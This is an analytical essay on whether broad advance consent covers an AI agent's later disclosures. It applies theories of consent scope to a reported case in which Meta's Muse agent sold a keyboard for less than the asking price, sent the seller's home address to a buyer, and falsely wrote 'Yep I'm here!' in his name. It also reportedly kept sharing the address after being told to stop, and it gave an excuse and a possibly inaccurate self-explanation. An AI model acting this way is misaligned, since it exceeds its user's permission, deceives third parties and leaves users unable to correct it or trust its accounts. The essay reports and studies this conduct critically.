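# Does broad advance consent cover an AI agent's later sensitive disclosures?

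## A standing permission and a disclosed home address

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending messages or filling in forms, often while the user is busy with something else. People commonly give an agent broad permission to act once, when they set it up. The agent may later disclose information about a person to a recipient who did not have it, and the user may never have imagined that disclosure when granting permission. The question is whether advance consent, meaning consent that a person gives before knowing the particular act it will have to justify, makes the disclosure permissible. Research ethicists have faced the same problem with patients who donate tissue for studies nobody has yet designed, and lawyers have faced it with customers who accept terms they have not read.

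### The sale of a keyboard

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, gave Muse, Meta's personal agent, the job of selling a Logitech MX Keys Mini keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He told Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, that he went into it "like a guinea pig". The Guardian published the fullest early account on 28 September, after reading the messages and speaking to both seller and buyer. Other outlets drew on it, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises it at length.

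Muse was only weeks old. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reported the announcement on a Tuesday and said the United States would get the agent first. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* (2026) dates Meta's post to 8 September. According to Bot Mutiny, The Guardian dates the American release to 22 September, which is hard to reconcile with reports from the second week of the month that the rollout had begun.

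According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Robb set up the sale by giving Muse his address as the pickup location, along with pickup times and payment options, and told it to keep its conversations with buyers "short, casual, and human". The asking price was 15 Canadian dollars. When Muse requested permission to handle the Marketplace messages, Robb chose "Allow Always" over the other option, "Allow One Time". This was a standing permission, which lets an agent repeat a kind of action without asking again.

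On the Saturday, a buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available, and Robb's account immediately replied that it was. Muse accepted an offer of 10 dollars and sent Usman the street address of Robb's building. Usman drove over with his wife and daughter, arrived around 9:15 p.m., and sent messages and a photograph of the door. At 9:27 Muse answered "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out and did not know about Usman. Usman gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. Muse later apologized from Robb's account, still in the first person, with the excuse that he had got tied up.

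Robb learned of this from Muse late that night. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) takes the times from a screenshot of Muse's messages to Robb, and reports that Robb then told the agent never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first.

He wrote on Threads that he chose "Allow Always" believing Muse would still ask for his approval before accepting an offer. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he also expected a separate request before any buyer came to his building. He told the Guardian that he had entered the address but had never given Muse permission to share it with potential buyers.

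David Singleton gave Meta's first public answer. Constantin places him on the Muse team, but the Guardian (in Bot Mutiny's summary) calls him co-founder and chief executive of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and EconoTimes calls him an executive there, which is the safest description. Singleton wrote that when Meta had looked into similar reports before, it had "consistently learned" that Muse was following instructions and had asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already at the building. Meta then reviewed the activity with Robb. According to EconoTimes, a minor outlet, Singleton said the review found "no breach of privacy controls", and Robb said he had learned that the standing permission covered a reply template with his address in it. Meta told him it would make the prompt clearer.

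Robb told the Guardian that he later instructed Muse to stop giving out his address and then asked friends to test whether it would. "And it literally gave my address out to five people," he said.

### Two readings of the same two acts

On a reading favourable to Meta, Robb authorised everything that mattered. He typed the address into a field for the pickup location, which has no use unless a buyer eventually learns it. Muse did not take it from a private file he had forgotten about. He then allowed Muse to answer buyers, choosing the option with the word "Always" in it over one that would have covered a single occasion. A buyer who has agreed to collect an item will ask where to go, and an agent that couldn't answer would be much less useful for selling.

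Robb acknowledges that he gave Muse his address and allowed it to reply to buyers automatically, but he denies that the two together permitted it to share the address. In his reading, supplying the address told Muse where a pickup would take place if he agreed to one, but did not settle whether Muse could include it in replies. Similarly, a homeowner who gives a house-sitter the alarm code and asks them to answer the phone has not agreed that callers may have the code. In *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, a post for the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) sees a general risk that agents may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or to commit the user to a meeting.

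The most quotable evidence for Robb's side is a text that Muse generated when he asked what had happened. According to that text, Muse had "incorrectly treated those two things as permission" to put the address into replies, and had never asked for consent. This deserves less weight than the coverage gave it, because a language model's explanation of its own conduct is also generated text and can be wrong. In a separate dispute that same month, over whether Muse had read a columnist's private messages, Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, concluded that Muse had made up its first explanation of how it got them. Even an accurate account of Muse's processing could not show what Robb had agreed to, which depends on what he did and what the prompt conveyed to him.

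The timing of the disclosure is better evidence. Robb told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, that Muse gave the address "when the guy asked and it accepted the offer", which is when most sellers would give it. If Muse had authority to close the deal, sending the address was hardly a further liberty. If it didn't, the address went to a man with whom Robb had no agreement. The dispute over the address is therefore largely about whether Muse could accept 10 dollars for the keyboard. A prompt about answering messages gives Meta little support on that point because, although haggling happens in messages, permission to answer them doesn't obviously include permission to agree to a sale.

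The favourable reading shows that Robb foresaw some buyer learning his address, but not that he let Muse choose which buyer and when. It doesn't show consent in the case of the five friends, because Robb had explicitly said no by then.

### What an agent can read and what it may pass on

An agent can act for the user as well as answer questions, as a chatbot does. Winnipeg Free Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) illustrates this with email. A chatbot helps to draft a message, whereas an agent can receive a colleague's email, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply. Muse does this from its own computer in Meta's cloud, with its own browser, and keeps working after the user closes the app.

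The more access such an agent has, the more useful it is. Gear Live's *Meta's Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) lists what Meta wants users to connect: the inbox, the calendar, smart-home accounts and a working payment card. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*, agents in general need wide permissions to gather information and act on it. Sataua quotes Veronica Rivera, of Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, who compares using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list".

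Keys give access, which is different from permission to disclose. An agent has access to information when it can read it, and discloses it when it passes it to someone who lacked it. A bank clerk can read thousands of balances but may disclose almost none of them. Robb's case shows the difference because nobody disputes the access, since he supplied the address on purpose. The case of the private messages was a dispute about access. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had read his messages unasked, and Meta denied that it had done so without his consent. Reece found by experiment that Apple's operating system blocked a test program from the message database unless the user had granted full access to the disk.

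Meta's controls address part of this problem. According to Axios, users can separate read access from write access (permission to send, post or change things) and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, while a separate system called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. But write access doesn't specify what the agent may write. A Marketplace reply confirming that a keyboard is available and one containing a street address are the same kind of action. PPC Land reports that Muse stops to ask before it sends an email or spends money. Disclosing Robb's address involved neither, and "Allow Always" already covered Marketplace replies.

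The problem grows with every account the user connects. Suppose someone gives an agent eight permissions, which let it read five sources (the inbox, the calendar, a saved address, the smart-home account and the card) and write through three channels (email, Marketplace messages and web forms). The agent can now carry information from any source through any channel. That makes fifteen routes, and the user considered none of them as a route. The recipient on each route may also be anybody. Arntz advises users to check the possible recipients separately, because "anyone who messages me" is a very different audience from "people I approve".

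The agent could ask the user to approve each route or each message, but people then start to approve without reading, a risk that Meta's executives raised with Axios. If the agent doesn't ask, it may disclose something that no later change of settings can undo. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, told Sataua that a user can withdraw an agent's access but cannot take back the data it has already seen. The same is true, even more so, of an address that a stranger has read. Marketplace, where such mistakes could happen, is large. When Meta (2026) introduced AI replies to Marketplace buyers in March, before Muse existed, it counted more than 3.5 million new listings a day in the United States and Canada.

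### Specific, broad and blanket consent

Consent can be specific, broad or blanket. Specific consent covers one described act, use or recipient. Robb would have given it if he had told Muse to send Usman the address of the building at six o'clock that evening. Broad consent covers a bounded class of future acts whose details are not yet known. Robb would have given it if he had said, "Arrange a pickup for the keyboard with any buyer who offers at least 12 dollars, and give that buyer the address." He would have known what sort of person could come and on what terms, though not who. Blanket consent covers future acts with no stated bounds, as when a user tells an agent to do whatever it thinks best with everything in the account.

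Broad consent differs from blanket consent, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Broad consent sets limits that a later act can exceed, whereas a user who gave blanket consent has no stated limit to point to when objecting to a later act. Anyone who defends blanket consent has to explain how a person can agree to acts they know almost nothing about.

"Allow Always" falls between broad and blanket consent. Like broad consent, it was limited, covering only Marketplace messages and not letting Muse post on Robb's behalf elsewhere. Within that limit, as Robb describes the prompt, it did not restrict what the messages could contain, who could receive them or what they could commit him to, so it was close to blanket consent as to content. Many standing permissions are like this because software can distinguish a message from a purchase much more easily than a harmless message from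 a damaging one.

### What "was it allowed?" can mean

Robb and Meta could each be right about something, because whether Muse was allowed to send the address involves several questions.

One question is whether Robb's consent was valid at all. That depends on competence, voluntariness and understanding. A child's click fails for lack of competence, and a click that an employer demanded as a condition of keeping a job may not be voluntary. Robb was an adult who chose freely, so only his understanding is in doubt, and he has said that the prompt was easy to overlook. But if he understood so little that his consent was void, Muse had no permission to send even the first reply about the keyboard's availability. Robb does not claim that, and he says he meant Muse to answer messages.

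His complaint is really about scope, the range of acts that a valid consent permits. A patient who validly consents to an operation on the left knee has not consented to one on the right. Scope and validity can be hard to separate in practice, because a misunderstanding may either void a consent or only narrow it, and it takes an argument to show which. The remedies still differ, since doubts about validity point to clearer prompts, which Meta has promised, and doubts about scope point to permissions that specify content and recipients.

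Consent does not settle whether a disclosure is appropriate. If a user collapses at home and the agent gives the address to an ambulance crew, hardly anyone would object, even though no permission covered the disclosure. A disclosure can also be inappropriate despite valid consent. Suppose Robb had shared his flat with a friend hiding from a violent former partner, and had knowingly let Muse send the address to every buyer. His consent would have been valid and would have covered the messages, but the address was also information about the friend, who had agreed to nothing. An agent's user is often only one of several data subjects, the people whom the information is about.

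The word "allowed" is also ambiguous between kinds of permission. An agent has technical permission when the software lets the action go through. It has legal permission when the action breaks no law or binding agreement. It has moral permission when a person's consent makes the action no longer a wrong to them. A neighbour with a spare key is technically able to walk in at any hour, but having the key doesn't settle whether they may. Singleton's finding of "no breach of privacy controls" is about technical permission and may well be correct, since the setting was on and the reply went out under it. Robb's complaint was that he had never agreed to the plan. That is a moral complaint, and the setting is relevant to it but not enough to decide it.

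These kinds differ most in the test with the five friends. Robb's instruction to stop ended any moral permission Muse had to share the address, because this kind of consent lasts only as long as the person maintains it. The messages still went out. If "Allow Always" was still on, the technical permission remained after the consent it was supposed to record had ended.

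## What a general permission covers

When Robb chose "Allow Always", he did not know that a man called Usman would want the keyboard, what Usman would offer or when he would turn up. That alone does not put Usman's visit outside the permission. People who consent to an act know only a fraction of the facts about it, so a theory of scope has to explain which gaps in their knowledge matter.

### Open but bounded

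Neil Manson, a philosopher at Lancaster University, argues in *The Scope of Consent* that all consent is broad. Someone who lends a camera may have no idea what pictures the borrower will take, and someone who lends a car does not expect the borrower to phone at every junction. Consent can be broad because it applies to types of act. Collecting the camera in an eagle-patterned tie and collecting it in a beagle-patterned tie are different particular acts, but the lender has permitted both.

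Permission for countless acts is still not permission for any act whatever. Manson compares it to a customer's request for five red apples. The shopkeeper may pick any five red ones, but not four, and not green ones. A biobank, which stores human tissue and data for research, relies on the same feature of consent on a much larger scale, because researchers may use one sample repeatedly in studies that nobody had planned when the donor gave it. Manson thinks donors can plainly permit this. But what they permit is research, and the biobank may not sell their data or pass it to the police or an insurance company. (Informed consent, as medical ethics understands it, demands more, and Manson leaves it aside.)

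Robb's permission was open in the same way. It covered replies he never read, to people he had never heard of. If his only complaint is that he didn't foresee Usman, it is as weak as a camera owner's complaint that he didn't foresee a photograph of a lighthouse. Robb has to show that the permission had a limit and that sending the address exceeded it.

### Which details count

Consent can cover more than the person intended to permit. Manson gives the example of a patient who lets a clinician take blood with a syringe that, unknown to her, was made in Scotland. She cannot have intended to permit a puncture by a Scottish syringe, yet the clinician does her no wrong. If consent covered an act only as the person had imagined it, it would never cover anything, because every act has features that nobody thought about.

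Manson's solution, which draws on the legal theorist Heidi Hurd, is to look at the norms that make consent necessary. Puncturing someone's skin without consent violates a right, so the patient must know that she is permitting a puncture. But no norm forbids the use of Scottish goods, so she need not know that the syringe was made in Scotland. Her consent then covers the otherwise prohibited acts that she has the power to permit and intends to permit, when done by the particular people she has in mind.

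This sorts the facts of the keyboard sale fairly well. Usman's name is like the syringe's country of origin, a detail that consent need not cover. But a helper ordinarily needs the owner's permission to agree a price for his property or to tell a stranger where he lives, so Robb had to intend to permit those acts under some such description. "Replying to messages" is arguably not specific enough, since it identifies the act by its channel and leaves out the feature that calls for consent.

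A person's permission also covers only acts that the person has the power to permit. In *Conditional Consent*, Chadha (2021) imagines that Penelope tells a friend he may borrow her car and use her pen, but the pen belongs to someone else. Her words describe both acts, but she has waived rights only over the car. Similarly, Muse deceived Usman by saying "Yep I'm here!", and Robb could not have waived Usman's claim to an honest answer through any setting.

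Manson then supposes that the patient has a phobia of Scottish things. If she tells the clinician, the syringe's origin becomes significant, and using a Scottish one would wrong her. Philosophers disagree about whether it would still wrong her if she could easily have said so but kept quiet. Those who think consent happens in the mind hold that it would, though the clinician would be blameless, while those who think consent is a public act, like a promise, hold that it would not. Manson leaves this open, but adds that, as a principle of ordinary communication, people should make known any departure from the shared background.

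Robb's belief that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer was an undeclared limit of this kind. Whether he should have declared it depends on whether it was peculiar, like the phobia, or normal. With a human helper it would have been normal, since most people would ring the owner before taking a third off the price and sending a stranger round in the evening. But Muse was a few weeks old, and its users had no settled practice to rely on. Meta, which wrote the prompt, was in a better position than Robb to fill that gap. Manson describes people settling the scope of a consent by question and counter-offer ("How long do you want it for?"), and a prompt with two buttons doesn't allow for that. But Robb could type instructions to Muse, and did so to ask for short, casual messages, so his silence about prices counts a little against him.

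### Three accounts of scope

In the introduction to his book *The Scope of Consent* (2021), the philosopher Tom Dougherty asks which principle governs the scope of consent, and the book then compares three accounts. Their differences are easiest to see when a host who is going out for the afternoon tells a guest, "Make yourself at home."

On the intention account, the host's consent covers an act if she meant to release the guest from a duty not to do it. *The Permissive Intention Principle*, a chapter of Dougherty's book, argues for this account on the grounds that control over whether one consents has little value without control over what one consents to. The account fits naturally with the view that consent is simply a mental attitude, which Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend against Dougherty in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. They accept that a promise has to reach the person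 it is made to, but deny that the same is true of consent.

The communication account requires both the host's intention and the guest's correct understanding of it. The motivation, Woodard explains in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, is that if consent is a way of controlling what other people do, it works only when they act because of it. So if the host means to include the piano but the guest takes her remark as a mere pleasantry, the piano stays off limits.

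Dougherty rejects both accounts because both make the giver's intention necessary. Woodard illustrates the problem with an owner who lends out a summer home and says, "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever. The guest's dog is a Labrador. Woodard's intuition is that the guest may bring it, even if the owner privately meant to exclude Labradors. In a similar case from Manson's *Permissive consent* (2016), an employee tries to please her boss by offering a ride on her vintage motorcycle, privately sure that it won't start. It does start, and it is hard to see how the boss wrongs her by riding it.

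On Dougherty's own evidential account, a permission's scope depends on what the evidence supports about the giver's will. Suppose the host hates anyone touching her piano but says nothing and leaves it open with music on the stand. Suppose she also has a bottle of wine labelled "for our anniversary" and privately meant her offer to include it. On the evidential account, the guest may play the piano but not open the wine. On the intention account, the guest may open the wine but not play the piano. On the communication account, the guest may do neither, since the host did not intend the playing and the guest could not have understood the offer to include the wine. But on all three accounts the guest may not read the letters in the host's desk, assuming an ordinary host who had no thought of allowing it. People do read their own letters at home, so the literal breadth of a phrase is a poor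 guide to the breadth of the permission.

Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, reproduces the Due Diligence Principle, which states the evidential account exactly. X's consent covers Y's doing A at a time *t* when, and only when, all three of these conditions hold:

1. X is giving consent at *t*, or gave it earlier and has not revoked it;
2. the reliable evidence available at *t* gives enough support to the reading that X means the consent-giving behaviour to apply to Y's doing A; and
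3. the enhanced reliable evidence at *t* gives that reading enough support too.

Evidence is reliable if both parties must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. It may include conventions, the setting, earlier dealings and knowledge of the consent-giver's preferences, and Dougherty gives none of these priority. Enhanced evidence is the evidence Y would have after making the inquiries Y has a duty to make. How much support is enough depends on how bad a misunderstanding would be. One reviewer, Ichikawa, takes "available" evidence to mean the relevant evidence that Y has, while another, Woodard, includes evidence that Y could draw on without being aware of it.

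The principle rests on Dougherty's view that consent matters because Y can point to it when X demands a justification. Y can point to behaviour that expressed X's will, whether a permission, a request or an invitation, but not to a thought in X's head.

### The keyboard sale under each account

The intention account favours Robb. If he expected Muse to come back to him first, as he says, he meant to let it answer questions about the keyboard but not to close a deal or bring someone to his door. The weakness is that only Robb can report what he meant, and he did so after things had gone wrong. The communication account gives the same result, because Robb could not have communicated an intention he didn't have.

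On the evidential account, the first condition holds because Robb had chosen "Allow Always" and had not withdrawn it by the Saturday. The evidence on the second condition is mixed. The word "Always" and the address in the pickup field support Meta. The asking price of 15 dollars, with no lower figure authorised, supports Robb as far as the deal is concerned. Whether the reply template containing his address supports Meta depends on how visible it was. If it was in plain view when he made his choice, he approved a message that gave the address, which is good evidence that its recipients were allowed to have it, whatever he privately expected. If it was somewhere an ordinary user wouldn't look, he need not accept it as evidence of what he meant.

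Robb has said that the prompt was easy to overlook. Meta's promise to make it clearer is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. Arntz advises users to treat an agent's setup screen as a security review. This is sound practical advice, but it leaves the inquiry to the person giving consent, whereas Dougherty's third condition concerns the inquiry the receiver owed.

Muse could have learned with one question to Robb that he was out and had not agreed to 10 dollars. Whether it had a duty to ask is less clear, since people choose "Allow Always" partly to avoid being asked, and an agent that checked every reply would be of little use. But the duty grows with the stakes, and here a few seconds of Robb's attention would have prevented a stranger's wasted trip to his building. The deal therefore seems to fall outside his consent on the evidential account as well. The address is outside it too,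 unless the template was in plain view, since Muse would then have had much less reason for doubt.

So whether the accounts disagree depends on a fact that outsiders don't know. If the template was conspicuous, the intention and communication accounts still support Robb about the address, but the evidential account supports Meta. If a seller was instead privately happy for any buyer to have the address, but their prompt mentioned only questions about the item, the intention account would allow the disclosure and the other two would not.

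None of this affects the test with the five friends. Robb had told Muse to stop, so he no longer intended to permit anything of the kind, and Dougherty's first condition is not met. This would be true even if Muse had never properly processed the instruction, since Dougherty holds that a person can revoke consent without the other party registering it. Ichikawa dislikes Dougherty's example but accepts the point.

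### Objections to letting evidence decide

Ichikawa thinks that Dougherty confuses whether someone has consented with whether the other person has done enough to make sure. Consider a patient who agrees to a procedure in faltering English, leaving the doctor unsure whether she means to agree to a biopsy. On Dougherty's principle, she has not yet consented to one. If the doctor then looks into how she speaks and how well she knows medical terms, and concludes that she did mean it, she now has consented. Ichikawa finds this strange because she has done nothing in the meantime, and would rather say that she consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to make sure. In another of Ichikawa's examples, someone asks to use a back yard to meet friends, and a passing train drowns out the owner's yes. If the person who asked goes ahead without checking, they are careless about the owner's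 rights but do not violate them.

Dougherty once held something closer to this. Dougherty's 2018 paper *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* argued for a duty to investigate whether a sexual partner is willing, and presented it as one that people could accept whether or not they thought consent was purely mental.

Keeping the duty separate seems better for agents too. If Muse sends the privately happy seller's address on an unclear permission, Dougherty has to call it a disclosure without consent. Ichikawa can call it carelessness that happened to violate nobody's rights, which is probably closer to how the seller would see it. On Ichikawa's view, if an agent never checks, one can also criticise how it treats all its users, including those who would have been content with the result.

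Another of Ichikawa's objections concerns prejudice. Suppose a doctor with a foreign degree works among people who are often xenophobic. The evidence doesn't settle whether any given patient means to permit an operation by a foreign-trained doctor. Under Dougherty's principle, a doctor who operates without asking acts outside the patient's consent, even if that patient doesn't care where the doctor trained. An agent would similarly have to find out whether the seller objects to buyers of some religion before replying to one. Manson's test avoids this result because no norm makes a surgeon's place of training subject to the patient's permission unless the patient raises it.

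Woodard's objections are more about whether the account is coherent and whether anyone could use it. Dougherty thinks people cannot consent by accident, but allows that their consent may cover acts they never meant to permit. Robb tapped the button deliberately and, on this account, would have unwittingly permitted the disclosure if the template was conspicuous. Woodard asks why people should control whether they consent but not what their consent covers. Defenders of the intention account also have a reply to the Labrador case that Dougherty does not consider. They can say that the owner did not consent and that the guest is merely blameless. Usman seems to have been blameless in the same way, since he had every reason to think the seller had invited him, though the seller had not.

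Woodard's most practical complaint is that the principle gives little guidance. To apply it, a person has to weigh conventions, history, personality and stakes, and know what each side must reasonably accept, without a definition of "reasonably". In a thought experiment the author supplies these facts, which Woodard compares to having an examiner's answer key. Nobody has that information for the Muse dispute, and Robb and Meta would probably disagree about how closely a reasonable user reads a prompt. This counts against using the principle to settle such disputes, but much less against using it to describe what they are about.

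### Limits on consent and conditions for it

A user who does state a restriction can do it in one of two ways that Chadha distinguishes. The user can limit what the consent covers, waiving some rights and keeping others, or make the act of consenting conditional, so that if the condition fails, the user has not consented to anything. In Chadha's example of conditional consent, Aliyah tells Beau on Monday that if he visits his mother on Wednesday, she consents to his entering her apartment on Friday. If he doesn't make the visit, he has no permission from Aliyah at all.

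Chadha gives two arguments that conditional consent is possible, the first of which compares consent with commands. A doctor tells a nurse, "If the patient is alive in the morning, change the bandages." If this were an unconditional command to make an if-then statement true, the nurse could obey it by killing the patient. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington avoids that absurdity by holding that the doctor has commanded nothing unless the patient survives the night. Chadha suggests that consent can work the same way.

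The second argument concerns rights. We could redescribe Aliyah's consent as limited in scope, so that it covers Beau's entry only after he has visited his mother. People can waive only rights that they have, so on this description Aliyah must have a right against the combination "Beau enters, having visited his mother". She has that right if anyone with a right against *p* also has a right against *p* and *q*, whatever *q* is. Chadha calls this principle the Conjunction Thesis. People who accept it can treat every condition as a limit on scope. Others doubt that Aliyah has the combined right, because they think Beau's dealings with his mother are none of her business. They need conditional consent to explain how she can still set the terms on which he enters her home.

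In the keyboard sale, "Sell to anyone who offers at least 12 dollars" would be a limit. It would rule out Usman's 10-dollar offer, but Muse could keep dealing with other buyers. "You may handle my messages this weekend if I confirm on Friday that I'm in town" would be a condition. If Robb never confirmed, Muse would have no permission even to say that the keyboard was available. Robb's actual expectation looks like a limit, since he wanted Muse to answer buyers without agreeing to a deal. Software can check each message against a limit as it goes along, but it must check a condition before it does anything.

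Chadha does not settle whether consent can depend on any condition the person chooses. If a user allowed replies "as long as none of them ever causes me trouble," whether this morning's message was permissible would depend on what happens next month.

### What the person would have said

Where nobody stated a limit, a guess about what the person would have said is not a reliable test of scope. A company may argue that the user would have agreed if asked, and the user may argue that they would have refused had they known.

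Ichikawa describes a case of Dougherty's in which Anarchist is willing to let others use their property but has never told anyone. Joyrider breaks into Anarchist's car, drives it around and returns it. Dougherty concludes that Joyrider acted without consent, even though Anarchist was willing. Alexander and colleagues would give more weight to Anarchist's state of mind, but even they require an attitude that the person actually has, and "he would have agreed" describes an attitude the person never formed. This matters because, on Manson's account, the power to consent is radically discretionary, meaning that people may use it for good reasons, for bad ones or on a whim. Even if someone had correctly predicted that Robb would have taken 10 dollars, Robb would still not have made the decision. Sataua reports that Robb and the buyer eventually made amends, but that doesn't change what Robb had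 agreed to beforehand.

An agent can legitimately use predictions about its user to interpret an instruction the user really gave. If Robb had routinely accepted a third off his prices, that would be some evidence that he meant "handle the messages" to include accepting that discount again. The danger is that an agent that predicts its user well may go from interpreting instructions to inventing them.

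Consent is not void just because the person would have refused had they known more. Manson gives the example of a woman who consents to casual sex with a man who, unknown to her, takes it as the start of a relationship and then pesters her for weeks. Another example is a seller who authorises a sale at 10 dollars and learns the next day that someone else would have paid 20. In a 2013 paper, Dougherty held that sex is non-consensual if it has any feature to which a person's will is opposed, but he has since given up this view. Ichikawa points out that it has an unwelcome consequence. If someone's partner would refuse anyone of a certain ancestry, a person with that ancestry would seriously wrong the partner by not disclosing it.

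Asking whether someone would have refused still helps identify the fact that made the difference. We can then ask, as Manson does, whether that fact concerns something that needed permission. Robb would have refused if he had known that Muse would give his address to a man he had no agreement with, and sharing the address did need permission. He might also have refused if he had known that Usman would leave him a negative rating, but the rating was just a bad result, not something that needed his permission.

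### Who receives the consent?

Consent is always given to a particular person or organization. For example, lending a motorcycle to one friend does not give another friend permission to ride it. In Robb's case, the recipient of the consent could be Muse, Meta or both.

Muse probably cannot be the receiver in the full sense. Consent releases someone from a duty, and few people think that current software has duties to its users. In *Permissive consent*, Manson argues that to consent is to act with the intention of changing another party's reasons by getting them to recognise that intention. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, asks more of the receiver than most theories do. Full consent requires the giver to have the right state of mind and the receiver to be sensitive to it. Without that sensitivity, the consent is defective, and the receiver may still owe an apology, compensation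 or an explanation. Renzo is writing about people, and software that responds to a setting is arguably sensitive in a limited way, but the setting may no longer match what the user wants, as in the test with the five friends. Renzo also holds that consent protects the receiver's interest in not becoming a wrongdoer, and it is hard to see how Muse could have that interest.

Meta is a better candidate. It owes duties to its users, it wrote the prompt, and it can apologise and pay compensation. Robb is probably best described as having permitted Meta to operate Muse for certain purposes on his behalf, and it would be wrong to conclude that he had permitted Meta's staff to hand out his address. If Meta is the one permitted, then on the evidential account, at least under Woodard's broader reading of available evidence, everything in Meta's systems would count, whether or not Muse had consulted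 it. That includes the asking price and the absence of any message from Robb agreeing to a pickup.

Someone defending Meta might reply that Muse is only Robb's instrument, like an answering machine, so Robb disclosed the address himself and nobody needed his consent. This would be convincing if Muse had sent a fixed reply that Robb had written, but it is less convincing here because Robb did not make the decision to accept 10 dollars.

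In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), of the AI company Hugging Face, argue that AI makes it harder to tell who must respect the limits of a person's consent. Traditionally, whoever receives consent is responsible for staying within those limits. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a "responsibility diffusion" in which one firm collects the consent, others train and deploy the system, and later changes alter what it does. Their example is voice assistants, whose users agreed to be recorded to improve the service and learned years later that human contractors were listening. Responsibility is easier to assign in the Muse case because Meta ran the agent, the marketplace and the permission prompt.

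Pistilli and Trevelin are mainly concerned with a different problem, that AI systems can produce outputs that go beyond the permission given for the inputs. If a voice actor records samples for audiobooks, the resulting model could use the same voice to make political endorsements, give financial advice or deliver hate speech. Since nobody can foresee all such outputs, they conclude that informed consent becomes impossible. Manson's argument gives reason to doubt this. People normally consent without foreseeing every result, and the actor's consent was still meaningful because it was limited to audiobook narration, which gives the actor grounds to object to the hate speech. Pistilli and Trevelin's argument is stronger against permissions that merely mention "training AI models", where it is hard to say what would exceed the permission.

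They are writing about training data and generated media, and a street address in a message is neither. Muse sent an identifiable recipient what Robb had typed. "Yep I'm here!" is closer to their concern because Muse generated it. The statement was about Robb and in his name, but he had not supplied it anywhere, and it was false.

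## What people understand when they accept terms

Whether "Allow Always" covered Robb's address depends partly on what he could see when he chose it, but people can look at a prompt and still misunderstand it. If Robb understood too little, he gave no valid consent, so the question of what it covered doesn't arise. Research ethics has usually required a high level of understanding, and most people who click through terms of service would fall far short of it.

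### Three things to understand

Millum and Bromwich (2018) set a much lower standard in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. They argue that a competent adult who chooses freely has to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. A user who taps "Allow" thinking it closes an advertisement does not meet the first requirement.

The requirement to understand what one is consenting to is harder to specify, because every act has endlessly many true descriptions. A blood test is "doing something to someone's body", and it is also the movement of a steel cylinder in a certain direction at a certain speed. Millum and Bromwich, like Manson in the case of the Scottish syringe, choose the description that shows how the two people's rights will change. The patient must understand that a needle will go in and blood will come out. If his doctor,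 an amateur artist, asks, "May I draw your blood?" and he thinks she wants to sketch it, his yes permits nothing.

In their hardest case, Dr. Al-Bishi wants to biopsy Vincent's arm muscle and asks whether she may insert a needle. The consent form describes the needle accurately and Vincent may look at it beforehand, but he is squeamish and doesn't. He imagines an ordinary syringe. The doctor uses a gun needle, which is so much wider that he would have refused if he had known. Millum and Bromwich think that his consent depends on which category of needle each of them had in mind. They borrow from the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained how speakers convey more than their words literally mean. Two people have communicated only what the speaker meant to convey and the listener also took her to convey. For Vincent this gives three possible results:

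| What the doctor means | What Vincent takes her to mean | What he has permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A gun needle | Any medical needle | The gun needle |
| Any medical needle | An ordinary syringe | An ordinary syringe only |
| A gun needle | An ordinary syringe | Nothing |

The same three outcomes are possible in Robb's case. If Meta's prompt meant any reply Muse might compose, but Robb took it to mean answers to questions about the keyboard, he permitted only those answers. If he took it to mean replies of every kind but never pictured one with his address in it, he is like the Vincent who agreed to any medical needle, and his surprise doesn't narrow what he permitted. If Meta meant only the template containing the address and Robb meant only answers about the keyboard, he permitted nothing, and it is hard to accept that he didn't permit even Muse's first reply.

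On this account, consent depends on what each side actually meant and understood. A conspicuous template would make it more likely that Robb had understood, but would not settle the matter, though it might on Dougherty's evidential account.

### What the asker has to disclose

Most writers on research ethics hold that researchers must disclose certain facts because participants have to understand them. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, call this the standard view and point out that practice fits it badly. They cite a survey of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials. Twenty-nine percent wrongly agreed that researchers had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40 percent were unsure. Sixty-four percent did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If the standard view is right,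 a large share of these people never validly consented, yet there has been very little outcry. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the view is mistaken.

In their main argument, Millum and Bromwich compare two researchers who are testing a drug with several risks. The first knows of risks A and B and tells a participant about both. The second also knows of risk C but tells her participant only about A and B. Both add that there may be unknown risks. The two participants understand exactly the same things, yet only the first seems to have given valid consent, so the difference cannot lie in what they understood. Millum and Bromwich attribute it to the second researcher's conduct, because by withholding a fact she had reason to think relevant, she took control of a decision that belonged to the participant.

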